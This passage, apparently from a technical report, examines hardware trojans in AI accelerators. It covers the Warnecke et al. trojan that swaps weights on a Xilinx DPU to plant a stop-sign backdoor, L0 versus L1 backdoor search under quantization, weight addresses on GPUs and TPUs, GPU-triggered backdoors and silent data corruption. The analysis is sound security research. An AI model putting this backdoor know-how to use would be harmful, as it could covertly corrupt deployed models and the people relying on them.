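GPUs make the traffic harder to interpret. In *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2019), several of the same researchers monitored the memory and host connections of an ordinary Nvidia GPU. One convolutional layer could turn into more than ten kernels, and a typical network into 65 to 1,500. Nvidia's software library chose at run time among seven ways of computing a convolution. Using only each kernel's duration and traffic, the researchers misidentified about 30% of kernels. They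 reconstructed the networks' structure accurately after adding a method from speech recognition that accounts for which layers usually follow which.

A network's structure is therefore still visible in GPU traffic, but these researchers analysed recordings on other computers, with no tight limit on processing power. A trojan would have to do something similar inside the chip while the network was running. *Energon* (2025) has the same limitation as evidence about trojans. Its trained classifiers identified families of language models from a GPU's power use and temperature with 95% accuracy, and families of vision models with 91.25%. A model's family isn't enough to determine which of the numbers passing through a circuit a trojan should change.

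Hiding the addresses would defeat the memory trojan. Oblivious RAM does this by mixing real memory accesses with decoys, but Zhao and colleagues say it adds too much traffic for accelerators, which already need most of their memory bandwidth.

### A trojan that is empty at first

Warnecke and colleagues describe an attack with four stages, in which the attacker needs the network only from the second stage on. They don't try to infer anything about the network from its traffic.

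First, the attacker adds circuitry that can store a few replacement weights and swap them in at the right moment. At this point the storage is empty and the trojan does nothing. The researchers put it into the Xilinx Vitis AI DPU, a commercial design, where weights enter the chip from shared memory.

Second, after the chip is installed in a product, the attacker obtains the trained network and computes a small set of weight changes that make it misread stop signs when a square pattern is present. This doesn't require the original training data. The researchers used 30 photographs they took of stop signs in their own city.

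Third, the attacker converts the changes to the accelerator's number format and loads them into the trojan. Fourth, the owner runs the network as usual, and the trojan replaces the chosen weights as they arrive, leaving the copy in memory unchanged.

The team ran the attack on an FPGA board with a VGG-16 network that recognizes German traffic signs and a pattern covering 6.25% of the picture. With 30 changed weights, the attack succeeded 78.15% of the time and added 0.24% to the accelerator's circuitry. The success rate rose with more changed weights and levelled off at about 83% after 40. The accelerator took no more clock cycles than before. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at about 94%, the same as for the unaltered quantized network.

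The abstract describes the 30 weights as 0.069% of the model's parameters. That percentage fits the last layer alone, which has about 44,000 weights. VGG-16 has more than 14 million weights in its convolutional layers alone, so the 30 weights are a far smaller share of the whole network.

This attack is much more precise than the memory trojan's patch, and the attacker doesn't have to predict which network the chip will run. But it requires a second intrusion. Someone has to copy the network from a working device or from the company that deploys the model, then load the changes into the trojan. Warnecke and colleagues suggest doing this during a car's routine inspection, through a break-in or by remote access, and they consider the attack realistic for states and multinational companies. One advantage for such an attacker is that every car could carry the trojan while only a few received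 the changes.

The experiment doesn't test how the replacement weights would be loaded on a fixed chip. For convenience, the researchers put them into the trojan by installing a new FPGA configuration. Anyone who can do that can also add a trojan at the same time, as the researchers acknowledge, and so doesn't need one planted earlier. A fixed chip would need a hidden way to receive the weights, which the design calls for but the researchers didn't build. An attacker might use software already running on the machine, as some trojaned processors require, but that also takes access to the machine.

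### From 3 changed weights to 43,739

A trojan with little storage needs a backdoor that changes few weights. Warnecke and colleagues compared several ways of finding such a backdoor. One, L0 regularization, penalises every changed weight equally, however large the change. Another, L1 regularization, penalises the total size of the changes. The table shows how many weights each method had to change to reach a 90% success rate before quantization, and how many stored values differed from the original network's after quantization to 8 bits.

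| Pattern size (pixels) | L0, before | L0, after | L1, before | L1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 139 | 43,739 | 617 | 617 |
| 30 × 30 | 13 | 43,739 | 80 | 80 |
| 40 × 40 | 3 | 43,739 | 63 | 63 |
| 50 × 50 | 2 | 43,739 | 7 | 7 |

With a pattern of 40 by 40 pixels, L0 seems far better than L1 before quantization, since it changes 3 weights instead of 63. After quantization, L0 is useless for this trojan because more than 99% of the last layer's 44,032 stored weights (1,024 inputs × 43 classes) have changed. In a larger face-recognition network, quantization increased the number of weights changed by the L0 backdoor from 4 to more than 10 million, while the L1 backdoor still changed only 5.

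The cause is how quantization sets its scale. An 8-bit number has 256 levels, which the software spaces evenly between the smallest and largest weight. Suppose a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1. The levels, numbered from 0 to 255, are then 2/255 apart, and a weight of 0.5 falls on level 191 if the software rounds down. If the attacker raises a single weight to 3, the levels must cover −1 to 3, so they are 4/255 apart and the same weight of 0.5 falls on level 95. The value it represents has barely changed, but its byte in memory has changed from 191 to 95, and nearly all the other bytes have changed too.

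L0 tends to produce a few very large changes, which stretch the scale in this way. L1 spreads the changes over more weights and keeps each weight within the existing range. Even with L1, quantization weakened the backdoor. The network on the DPU was the one in the last row of the table, where seven changes were enough for a 90% success rate, but on the chip it took 30 changes to reach 78.15%.

An attacker who knows how the owner quantizes the network can plan for this, as these researchers did. The difficulty returns if the owner later requantizes the network with a different range. In the example, a trojan that still inserted level 191 to mean 0.5 would now insert a weight of about 2. Changing the range doesn't require retraining, so an owner could break the backdoor this way without noticing any difference in the network's normal answers.

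### Addresses and permutation

The data that reaches the DPU doesn't identify the network or the layer, but every load instruction must include the data's starting address in shared memory. The trojan compares this address with a stored list and replaces the chosen lines of data when it finds a match. Comparing addresses takes much less circuitry than recognising weights by their values.

The DPU's compiler rearranges a network's weights, and they go into shared memory in yet another order. To find the right addresses, the researchers had to work out both orders by experiment, partly by loading known test patterns. Their results apply only to one compiled network in one place in memory. If an update moved the network, the trojan would stop working or replace the wrong data. The general design is meant to keep the trojan inactive when any other network runs, but the DPU version checks only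 addresses, so it would presumably also damage another network that occupied the same ones.

Ordinary retraining may be less of an obstacle. Warnecke and colleagues trained three networks for 20 more rounds, applied the backdoor after each round, and found that it still had a high success rate. Their test didn't cover the DPU trojan's method of replacing weights in 16-byte lines. Each line holds 16 weights, so after an update, a trojan with 30 changes could return up to 450 neighbouring weights to their old values.

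Permutation is a more deliberate defence. It is the same reordering of hidden neurons that would leave HAMLOCK checking the wrong one, and Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, use it to line up separately trained networks. To see why the answers stay the same, let W and b be the weights and biases (constants added to each sum) of a hidden layer, V the weights of the next layer, x the input, and σ a function that acts on each neuron separately. If P is a matrix that reorders the neurons and Pᵀ restores their order, then

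V Pᵀ σ(P W x + P b) = V Pᵀ P σ(W x + b) = V σ(W x + b).

The owner stores PW, Pb and VPᵀ in place of W, b and V. The stored versions contain the same numbers in different positions. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) notes that similar reorderings exist for the channels of convolutional networks and for the attention heads of transformers, the type of network used in most language models.

In the small traffic-sign layer, stored row by row, setting the third number to zero turned "stop" into "right of way". If the owner swaps the second and third activations along with their weights, the stored numbers become 1, 2, 1, 3, 0, −1. Setting the third number to zero then lowers the "stop" score only from 9 to 8, and the network still outputs "stop". In a layer with 1,024 inputs, a random reordering leaves on average one input in its original position.

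Warnecke and colleagues propose permuting the weights as a countermeasure but don't test it. It would stop the backdoor from working but wouldn't reveal that the chip contains a trojan. An attacker who regained access to the device could also copy the new order and load a corrected set of changes, so the owner would have to reorder the weights regularly, perhaps each time the system starts. Permutation does nothing against the memory trojan, which doesn't target particular weights.

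### Would either attack work on Google's TPU?

Warnecke and colleagues state that their attack "carries easily over" to chips with fixed circuits. They give Google's TPU as an example because its architecture is similar to the DPU's. They cite *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), which describes the first TPU, in use since 2015.

The two designs are alike in the part that matters most for swapping weights. The TPU receives its instructions from a host computer and usually works through a network one layer at a time. Its weights are normally 8-bit integers stored in a separate memory. An instruction containing an address loads them onto the chip, where they pass through a small buffer before reaching the multipliers. A circuit that compared addresses and replaced a few bytes could plausibly fit there.

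It's less clear that the attacker would know which addresses to look for. The TPU's weight memory holds 8 gigabytes, enough for many networks at once, so a network's location could depend on what else the host has loaded. Jouppi and colleagues also mention that the driver software, which converts data to the TPU's own layout, changes frequently. Warnecke and colleagues, by contrast, controlled a single board and could check where every weight went.

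They also didn't show how an attacker would load the changes into a TPU. The attacker would first have to copy a model from Google's datacenters. Unless the attacker then reached every chip that served it, the backdoor would affect only some requests. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that the first TPU had a suitable place for such a trojan.

The memory trojan fits the first TPU less well, even though Hu and colleagues included a TPU configuration in their simulations. The real chip keeps intermediate results in 24 megabytes of on-chip memory, and pictures arrive from the host over a separate connection. Its external memory holds only weights, which don't change while the network answers requests. A trojan in that memory's controller would detect no pictures or bursts of writes. Pictures would be easier to find on the connection to the host, but the attacker would need to tamper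 with a different block.

The networks were different too. In July 2016, image-style convolutional networks accounted for only 5% of the TPU's work. Another 61% came from networks made up entirely of fully connected layers, so they lack the contrast between convolutional and fully connected layers. One of the two convolutional networks that Jouppi and colleagues measured also had no fully connected layer, so the memory trojan would have had no way to tell where that network ended.

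## One matrix multiplication on a datacenter GPU or TPU

The DPU trojan of Warnecke and colleagues identifies its target weights by their addresses, which the researchers determined by experiment on a single board. On a datacenter GPU, a weight's address depends on choices that engineers make after the chip is built. One example is the weight at row 1,000 and column 3,000, counting from zero, in a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, a size that occurs in language models with about 8 billion parameters. As in the traffic-sign layer, each row corresponds to one output and each column to one input, so this weight multiplies activation 3,000 and the product contributes to output 1,000.

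### Six addresses for one weight

If software stores the matrix by rows, this weight comes after 1,000 full rows and 3,000 weights from its own row, or 1,000 × 4,096 + 3,000 = 4,099,000 weights. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, so this one begins 8,198,000 bytes after the start of the matrix. If software stores the matrix by columns, 3,000 × 4,096 + 1,000 = 12,289,000 weights come first, and the offset is 24,578,000 bytes.

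Both orders are common. NVIDIA's *cuBLAS* (2026) explains that C and C++ programs store matrices by rows, while the company's library for matrix arithmetic uses columns for compatibility with Fortran programs. A program that stores its weights by rows can still use the library by declaring the matrix transposed, so knowing that a program uses the library isn't enough to determine the order of its weights.

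Operators also shard large models, dividing them among several GPUs. If they split this matrix by columns over eight GPUs, each one receives 512 columns. GPU 5 (again counting from zero) receives columns 2,560 to 3,071, and the weight is in column 440 of that group. Its offset there is (1,000 × 512 + 440) × 2 = 1,024,880 bytes.

| Arrangement | GPU | Offset in bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, by rows | Only one | 8,198,000 |
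| 16-bit, by columns | Only one | 24,578,000 |
| 8-bit, by rows | Only one | 4,099,000 |
| 4-bit, by rows | Only one | 2,049,500 (shared with a neighbouring weight) |
| 16-bit, by rows, columns split over eight GPUs | 5 | 1,024,880 |
| 16-bit, by rows, rows split over eight GPUs | 1 | 4,003,696 |

Suppose a trojan changes the two bytes at offset 8,198,000. In the first arrangement, this changes the intended weight. In column order, it changes the weight at row 3,000 and column 1,000. In the 8-bit version, it changes two neighbouring weights that belong to output 2,001. If the operator has split the matrix over eight GPUs, each GPU's share is only 4,194,304 bytes long, so the offset falls past the end of the share and the trojan changes whatever the software has stored there.

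These offsets count from the start of the matrix, and software also chooses where in memory the matrix starts. The 16-bit matrix takes up 32 mebibytes. According to Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, each Ironwood chip has 192 gibibytes of main memory, enough for more than 6,000 matrices of this size.

### What reaches the circuit

A trojan could sit at several points along the weight's route, with different information available at each. At the memory controller, a circuit receives addresses, the data stored there, and whether each request is a read or a write. The pattern of reads and writes can help distinguish weights from other data, since a chip answering users' requests reads the weights repeatedly without changing them. It doesn't help distinguish one weight matrix from another. The chip's caches also handle some requests, which therefore never reach the controller.

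A kernel then copies blocks of the matrix into small memories near the multipliers. MLC's *Data Layout and Its Notation* describes swizzling, a further rearrangement at this stage that changes where the values sit in on-chip memory but not their logical order in the block. Programmers use it to keep simultaneous requests from competing for the same part of that memory. A circuit on this load path can read local addresses and the size of each block. Depending on how the kernel loads its data, the request may also contain the dimensions of the whole matrix, which would be a useful clue.

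A circuit in the arithmetic units receives numbers and an instruction that specifies their format, but not the memory addresses the numbers came from. Nvidia's tensor cores multiply small blocks of matrices at once. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example of an instruction that covers a block of 64 by 128 outputs and 16 inputs. The same instruction can multiply weights by activations in one kernel and activations by other activations in the next.

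None of these places contains a label for the layer. Language models repeat the same matrix shapes from layer to layer, so the dimensions could match many layers. Nothing identifies the model either, and two models with the same architecture but different weights can produce the same sequence of requests.

Isolating one user is harder still. Servers process many requests together, and a kernel that has loaded a weight applies it to all of them. In a batch of 32 requests, changing that weight affects 32 users' answers. The hardware also has no record of the calculation's purpose, because output 1,000 of a middle layer has only the meaning it acquired in training.

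### Kernels, tiles and batches

A matrix library contains many kernels for the same multiplication and chooses among them using rules of thumb, or heuristics. Some software instead uses an autotuner, which times several candidates on the machine and keeps the fastest. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran the same autotuner with the same candidates on three Nvidia GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100. It chose the same configuration on all three GPUs for only three of nine matrix shapes. When they repeated the search on one A100, the fastest candidate changed for one of the nine shapes because two candidates were almost equally fast.

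One test case was a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix with a batch of 32. Tiles of 128 outputs would divide the work into only 32 pieces, too few for the A100's 108 cores. So the autotuner also split the 4,096 inputs into segments, letting different cores compute partial sums in parallel. It chose eight segments on the A100 and H100, and four on the L40S. The weight being traced, which multiplies input 3,000, falls in the sixth of eight segments on the A100 and H100, and in the third of four on the L40S. Within its segment, it is at position 24 of a 32-input block on the A100 and H100, and at position 56 of a 64-input block on the L40S.

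This choice affects the answer slightly because computers round after each floating-point addition, so the order of the additions matters. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. In the tests by Cooper and colleagues, the results for the 4,096-by-4,096 matrix were not identical when each of the three GPUs used its own choice.

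Batch size also changes how a kernel divides the work. With few requests, the kernel may have to split the sums to keep all the cores busy, while a larger batch has enough separate work to do so without splitting them. *CoRun* (2026) lists tile size, the number of partitions, the assignment of work to cores and the order of addition among the things that can change. Cooper and colleagues tested Nvidia's library at 12 batch sizes. At 11 of them, the result for one request differed from its result when run alone, for every matrix shape and GPU they tried.

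A busy server constantly changes the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) identifies varying batch sizes as the largest source of inconsistent answers in SGLang, a widely used inference server. According to *Vosti* (2026), a server may also divide a long prompt into chunks, compute several possible next tokens at once, or move and recompute the intermediate results saved for a conversation. A given user's activations therefore have no fixed place or time in the chip's work. Communication between GPUs adds further variation, because the order of the sums that combine results from several chips can also vary (*LLM-42*, 2026).

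These small differences can change the text a model generates. Cooper and colleagues found that the text differed between at least one pair of GPU types for 31% to 100% of test problems, depending on the model and the test, even though the models used ordinary 16-bit arithmetic and always chose the most likely token.

Such results are good evidence that chips add numbers in different orders, but weaker evidence that weights move. A larger batch may change which core multiplies the followed weight and which other numbers are processed alongside it, but the weight stays at the same address. Batching therefore disrupts a trojan in the arithmetic units much more than one at the memory controller that is triggered by an address. Identical results don't prove identical execution either. In one set of tests, Cooper and colleagues changed the tile's height and width without changing a single bit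 of the result.

The answers vary because the conditions change, not at random. Thinking Machines repeated one multiplication 1,000 times on the same GPU and got exactly the same bits each time. An attacker who knew the GPU, the software version and the batch could in principle predict how the chip would process a given weight, but someone who designed the chip before any of these existed could not.

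### Fusion, precision and library updates

Engineers often merge operations to save time, for example by joining weight matrices that receive the same activations so that the GPU can process them in a single multiplication. If software stacks three 4,096-by-4,096 matrices vertically and stores the result by columns, each column becomes three times as long. The example weight then moves from offset 24,578,000 to 73,730,000, assuming its matrix is on top, although its value and its role in the model stay the same. NVIDIA also warns that changing only the spacing between stored columns or rows can change the bits of a result.

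Another way is to combine several steps in one kernel, which can keep intermediate values out of main memory. Cooper and colleagues compare two programs that differ in this. The older one, LayerCast, stores weights in 16 bits but writes a temporary 32-bit copy of each matrix to memory during every pass through the model. The weight being followed would appear at offset 8,198,000 in the original and at 16,396,000 in the copy, and the multiplication would use the copy. Their own program, ReproFuse, converts the weights inside the chip, so the 32-bit version would never pass through a circuit at the memory controller. An operator could switch from one program to the other without retraining the model.

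The precision that a programmer requests isn't always the precision that the multipliers use. To speed up 32-bit arithmetic on some recent GPUs, Nvidia's library can represent each number as the sum of three 16-bit numbers:

a = a₀ + 2⁻⁸a₁ + 2⁻¹⁶a₂

Multiplying two 32-bit numbers that have each been split into three pieces requires nine smaller multiplications. A trojan in the arithmetic units built to recognise the original 32-bit weight would receive those pieces instead of the whole weight.

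In formats with very few bits, part of a weight's value is in a separate scale factor, so the same stored 4-bit number can represent 0.5 in one matrix and 0.05 in another. NVIDIA's *cuBLAS Patches* includes a fix for a bug in which the library ignored one of these scale factors and returned wrong results. Kernels can also handle scaling differently. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) considers pairs of 8-bit kernels that each give the same answer every time, but whose answers differ from each other.

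Updates can change any of these choices. NVIDIA guarantees identical results from its matrix library only when the software version, GPU architecture and number of cores are the same, and when programs share the GPU under certain conditions. Its patch notes list 14 patch releases for versions 12.8 to 13.4 of its software toolkit, and many of the fixes concern one kernel, one number format or one GPU generation. But most of these patches probably don't change where weights are stored.

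The changes therefore don't affect every attack equally:

| Change | Stored bits of the weight | Address | Where and when the chip multiplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | Same | Same | Often changes |
| Kernel or tile size | Same | Usually the same | Changes |
| Merging matrices | Same | Can change | Changes |
| Precision | Change | Changes | Usually changes |
| Sharding | Same | Changes | Changes |
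| Library update | Usually the same | Usually the same | Can change |

An attacker who relies on addresses has to worry mainly about sharding, precision and how the software loads the model. These change less often than batch sizes do, perhaps only when the operator deploys a new model or reorganises its servers. The weights are the most stable part, although the many papers on inconsistent GPU results could give the impression that everything in a GPU is constantly moving.

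### The more regular TPU

A GPU has many small cores, whose work depends on the kernel. A TPU has a few large matrix units, and a compiler plans their work in advance, as StorageReview explains. According to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*, each unit is a square grid of multipliers, 128 on a side in older TPUs and 256 in the v6e and TPU7x generations. The chip loads weights into the grid, then sends activations through it. Each multiplier passes its result to the next without accessing memory.

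An attacker could use this regularity. If the compiler cuts the matrix into aligned blocks of 128 by 128, the weight at row 1,000 and column 3,000 always goes to the multiplier at row 104 and column 56 of the grid, because 1,000 = 7 × 128 + 104 and 3,000 = 23 × 128 + 56. If the compiler transposes the matrix, the multiplier's row and column are swapped. But the matrix contains 1,024 such blocks, and one weight from each passes through the same multiplier. The attacker would still have to know which block was in the grid, which matrix it came from and which model the matrix belonged to.

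XLA, the compiler that prepares programs for TPUs, chooses how the matrix is laid out in memory. According to OpenXLA's *Tiled layout*, XLA divides a matrix of 16-bit numbers into tiles of 8 rows by 128 columns, stores the tiles one after another, and within each tile pairs every number with the one directly below it. Each pair fills 32 bits, which suits the hardware.

The followed weight is in the 126th row of tiles and the 24th tile of that row. Each row has 32 tiles, so 125 × 32 + 23 = 4,023 complete tiles come first, with 1,024 weights in each. The weight is in the top row of its own tile, after 56 pairs, or 112 weights. Its offset is therefore

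(4,023 × 1,024 + 112) × 2 = 8,239,328 bytes,

which is 41,328 bytes later than in ordinary row order.

This calculation assumes that XLA keeps the matrix's dimensions in their usual order and that the operator hasn't split the matrix among chips. OpenXLA's *Shapes and layout* shows that the compiler records a dimension order, a tiling and a memory location for each array separately, and it includes an example with a different order. Someone who obtained the compiled program could read the layout from it instead of reconstructing it from memory traffic. As with FINN, an attacker who has compromised the compiler has a large advantage over one who has compromised only the chip.

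*Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes one chip for training and another for serving models. The training chip's matrix unit has a native 4-bit format. Programmers can write their own kernels in Pallas. Programs for the previous generation also run on the new chips, because the XLA compiler adapts them to the hardware. The same source code can therefore become a different sequence of operations on each generation.

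Varying batch sizes affect TPUs too, according to Thinking Machines. The semantic gap is probably somewhat narrower on a TPU than on a GPU because a designer can better predict how weights move through the matrix unit, but what those weights do in the model is just as hard to predict.

### A backdoor triggered by the type of GPU

Differences between GPUs can hinder attackers, but attackers can also use them to trigger an attack. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026), Möller, Imgrund and colleagues altered models so that a chosen picture received one label on one type of GPU and a different label on another. The GPUs were ordinary Nvidia products with no trojan in them.

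Two GPUs can return slightly different results for the same calculation. In one test, an A100 and an H100 each used matrix multiplication to sum the squares of all the entries in a 100-by-100 matrix filled with 0.01. The exact answer is 1. The A100 returned about 0.99999994 and the H100 about 0.99999905, because the software had selected different kernels, which grouped the additions differently.

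A difference of a millionth rarely changes a model's answer, so the attacker makes the answer for one photograph unusually sensitive to it. In the traffic-sign layer, the "stop" logit was 9 and the "right of way" logit was 5, and no rounding error would reverse their order. If an attacker adjusted the weights until the same photograph gave 7.000001 and 7.000000, a tiny error could change the answer.

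The attack has two steps, which the researchers repeated up to six times:

1. They trained the model on one GPU to bring the chosen picture's two highest logits almost level. The training also penalised changes to the model's weights, so that other pictures would keep their labels.
2. They made 256 slightly different versions of the model and ran them on both GPUs, looking for one on which the GPUs disagreed. Half the versions had reordered neurons, and the other half had five flipped bits in their parameters.

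The reordering used in this attack is the same permutation that would defend against the DPU trojan by stopping it from finding its weights. On a real GPU, it also changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding.

The tests covered three image classifiers (ResNet-18, EfficientNetV2-S and a vision transformer) and five GPU setups from three generations, with 100 random ImageNet images for each pair of GPUs. With 32-bit numbers, the average success rate for each GPU and network was between 94% and 100%, with one exception. ResNet-18 on the A100 averaged 75% because one of its four partners was another A100, running in a virtual partition, and the two produced identical bits on that network, leaving no difference to exploit. In 16-bit formats, success was above 99% apart from the same exception. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance.

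Making only one of the five setups give the wrong label was harder, with success rates from 64% to 99%. The attack was also less reliable on several pictures at once, working more than half the time for up to four but not for larger sets.

All of these tests processed one picture at a time, whereas a busy server processes them in batches. Möller and colleagues also put copies of the chosen picture into batches of sizes the attacker had not planned for. Depending on the network and the GPUs, success stayed near 100%, fell to about 50% or 20%, or almost disappeared. When they ran the altered 32-bit models partly in 16-bit arithmetic, success fell to about 25% for the vision transformer, 20% for EfficientNet and 10% for ResNet. Changes like these weaken the attack, but an operator can't count on them to stop it.

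Further training is a much better defence. A single training step on 256 ordinary pictures left 5.98% of the backdoors working in the vision transformer, 0.34% in ResNet and none in EfficientNet. HAMLOCK survived fine-tuning because its altered model already gave correct answers, but this attack depends on a near-tie between two logits, which almost any change to the weights will break. Adding noise to the picture also works once the noise exceeds about 1,000 times the smallest difference the number format can represent. Möller and colleagues recommend that owners modify a model from an outside source before using it.

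This attack avoids the timing problem because the attacker prepares the model after the GPUs are on the market. The attacker needs the whole model, the exact picture, and access to both types of GPU or ones that behave identically. The attack targets one picture very precisely, but it only makes the GPUs disagree and doesn't let the attacker choose what the wrong label will be.

The result is consistent with the argument about programmable chips, because the GPUs contribute only a rounding difference and the altered weights determine which picture that difference affects. But it also shows that variation among GPUs does not provide security by itself. An attacker who controls the model can use the rounding difference to cause a chosen failure, much as HAMLOCK's altered neurons let a very simple circuit detect a patch.

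### Fleets that rarely change

This variation protects an operator less if its workloads seldom change. Large AI companies buy thousands of identical chips, run a small number of models on them and rely on a few software libraries. Gupta and Mugazambi describe groups of 9,600 TPUs and a network that can link more than 134,000. Google (2025) gave the duration of a large training job as "~months" on a slide at the Hot Chips conference. The model's shapes, precision and sharding may well stay the same throughout such a job.

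A language model's final matrix may also be recognisable by its number of outputs. In one of the Llama models that Cooper and colleagues tested, it has 128,256, one for each token in the vocabulary, which is far more than any other matrix in the model. A circuit that received the matrix dimensions could therefore recognise where the model computes its logits. This method would also work on other models with the same vocabulary, and it would still work after retraining. Sharding the matrix across eight GPUs might prevent recognition, since each GPU could hold only 16,032 of the outputs.

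Customers also want to be able to replay a model's exact answer for audits and debugging, and several recent papers on inconsistent results propose ways to fix the order of operations. Cooper and colleagues selected kernels by matrix shape alone and got identical results from those multiplications on all three GPU types. For the shapes their models used, fixing the configuration made the multiplication 1.4% slower than the fastest configuration in the median case and 21.9% slower in the worst. If operators adopt such methods widely, it will be easier for attackers to predict how a chip processes a given matrix. But operators could fix the order of additions to make answers reproducible and still store the weights at different addresses.

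Some fleets are less uniform than the objection assumes. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs, and Willison (2025) quotes the company saying that each platform "requires specific optimizations". InfoQ (2025) reports that a bug in the XLA compiler for TPUs affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, so the same model faced different software faults on different hardware. An attack prepared for the TPU version would not automatically work on the others, but it could reach every customer whose requests went to a TPU.

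Operators generally don't publish how long they keep a memory layout, so the objection is hard to test. Many layouts plausibly last for months, and defenders should assume they do. A long-lived layout would make later access more valuable to an attacker. Someone who learned the layout during deployment and could load it into a programmable trojan might be able to use one list of addresses on thousands of identical servers.

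A stable layout comes too late for an attacker without such access, who probably had to finish the circuit before anyone had chosen the model, the sharding or the software version. Training is also hard to target because every update changes the value at a given address, and that value's role in the model is still developing. With a stable address during training, the attacker can reliably cause damage but cannot yet choose a particular behaviour.

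## Faulty GPUs in language-model training: corruption that needs no knowledge of the model

Datacenter GPUs sometimes corrupt training runs by accident. A circuit may have a manufacturing defect or wear out after a year of heavy use, and the chip then occasionally returns a wrong number without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. A damaged circuit has no information about the model, so its effects are a reasonable guide to what a generic payload could do.

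Silent data corruption is rare on any one chip but occurs regularly in large clusters. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta blamed it for six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. Lei, Zheng and colleagues monitored 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance for *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (2026) and confirmed 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three of those incidents caused a visible failure.

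Studies of faulty GPUs probably understate how much damage a generic trojan could do and how hard it would be to find. An attacker can choose which circuit to alter and when the trojan acts, and can keep it inactive during tests, while a fault appears whenever heat, voltage and the numbers being processed happen to trigger it. A trojan added at the design stage would also be in every chip of that design, whereas faults occur independently in a few. The studies are more useful for judging how much an attacker could control without knowing the model.

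Training repeats one step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token at each point in a batch of text, and the software computes the loss, a number that falls as the predictions improve. In the backward pass, the software computes gradients, which give the direction to change each weight to reduce the loss. An optimizer then updates the weights. When many GPUs train copies of the same model, they average their gradients before the update, so an error in one GPU's gradients reaches every copy.

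### Fifteen faulty servers

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 servers that a cloud provider had withdrawn for failing tests for silent corruption. They paired each with a healthy server and ran identical training on both. The XLA compiler fixed the order of operations, so healthy servers produced bit-identical results and any difference had to come from the fault.

To find where errors arose, they compared the two servers after every attention and feed-forward block, the two main parts of each layer, and copied the correct values onto the faulty server before it continued. Three servers made no errors in this test. On the worst server, an average of 2.9% of the values leaving the attention blocks in the forward pass were wrong, and on another only about one in 15 billion. At one point, the wrong values in one server's backward pass were off by an average factor of nearly ten trillion. But when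 the researchers measured the gradients of a whole model, the error never exceeded 5.1% of their overall size.

Next, they let the errors accumulate while training a 32-layer model. The loss on every faulty server matched the loss on a healthy one almost exactly, but the weights drifted steadily away from the correct ones. One server made no errors until step 450, and then its weights drifted about as fast as those on servers that made errors far more often. Ma and colleagues conclude that a fault causes only a small initial difference in the weights, which training itself then enlarges.

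They also fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B on six sets of multiple-choice questions. The table gives the accuracy on three of these sets for the healthy server and three of the faulty servers.

| Server | CosmosQA | MathQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 90.79% | 37.22% | 83.80% |
| Healthy, training data in another order | 89.50% | 38.83% | 86.30% |
| Faulty server 6 | 0.00% | 36.92% | 84.70% |
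| Faulty server 11 | 90.61% | 36.82% | 87.10% |
| Faulty server 12 | 90.79% | 37.22% | 83.80% |

Server 6 ruined the CosmosQA model because the loss shot up too near the end of training for the model to recover. The server's other two models were ordinary. Server 11, which had made the most errors in the earlier test, produced a better OpenBookQA model than the healthy server did. Except in the ruined CosmosQA model, the faults changed the models' answers no more than shuffling the training data did.

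These servers had all failed a test, so the sample leaves out the faults that are hardest to find. Each model also trained entirely on one faulty server, which makes the effects more visible than they would be in a large cluster.

### One stuck wire

*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a two-core version of a production-class datacenter GPU at the level of logic gates. Each fault held one wire permanently at 0 or 1, which is about as small a change as an attacker could make. The simulations ran 63 short programs, mostly additions and multiplications in various number formats, and took more than three million simulator hours. About 25,000 cases ended in silent corruption, and in another 28,000 the GPU reported an error or hung.

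The wrong values formed regular patterns. A GPU runs copies of a program, called threads, in groups of 32, with each thread working on different numbers. Threads share circuits, so one bad wire can corrupt every eighth or sixteenth result. Lei and colleagues found a similar pattern on a real faulty GPU, where errors in a 768-by-2,048 matrix came mostly in runs of four neighbouring values, repeated at regular intervals. They traced the errors to a single matrix unit.

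How much damage a fault did depended on where the wire was. Faults in the logic that schedules work often corrupted 20% to 75% of a core's output, while faults in the arithmetic units usually corrupted less. An attacker could therefore learn from the chip's design roughly how many results a change would affect and how far apart they would be. But the attacker couldn't learn from the design which matrix entries those results belong to, because the kernel determines that.

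Just over half of the wrong values were zeros, 48% were ordinary-looking numbers, and only 1% were infinities or NaN ("not a number", the code for an undefined result). The share of zeros may be lower in real programs, because the test memory started out full of zeros and a fault that stopped a calculation left them in place. Training software commonly checks for infinities and NaN, but by this count the check would miss about 99% of wrong values when they first appear.

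### 7,664 training runs with one bad GPU

In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) tested how permanent faults affect a full training run. They simulated faults in the RTL of Nvidia's H100, collected more than 6,000 patterns of wrong values, and replayed them in software while training two versions of GPT-2, with 124 million and 355 million parameters. Each of the 7,664 runs used 16 H100s and treated one as faulty.

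The defect's location stayed fixed, but the layer and tile it corrupted changed at random, because a defect damages whatever work the GPU sends to it. This is an assumption of the experiment, not a result, but it describes the semantic gap well. A trojan that altered one multiplier and could not recognise its inputs would also corrupt whatever work the GPU sent to it.

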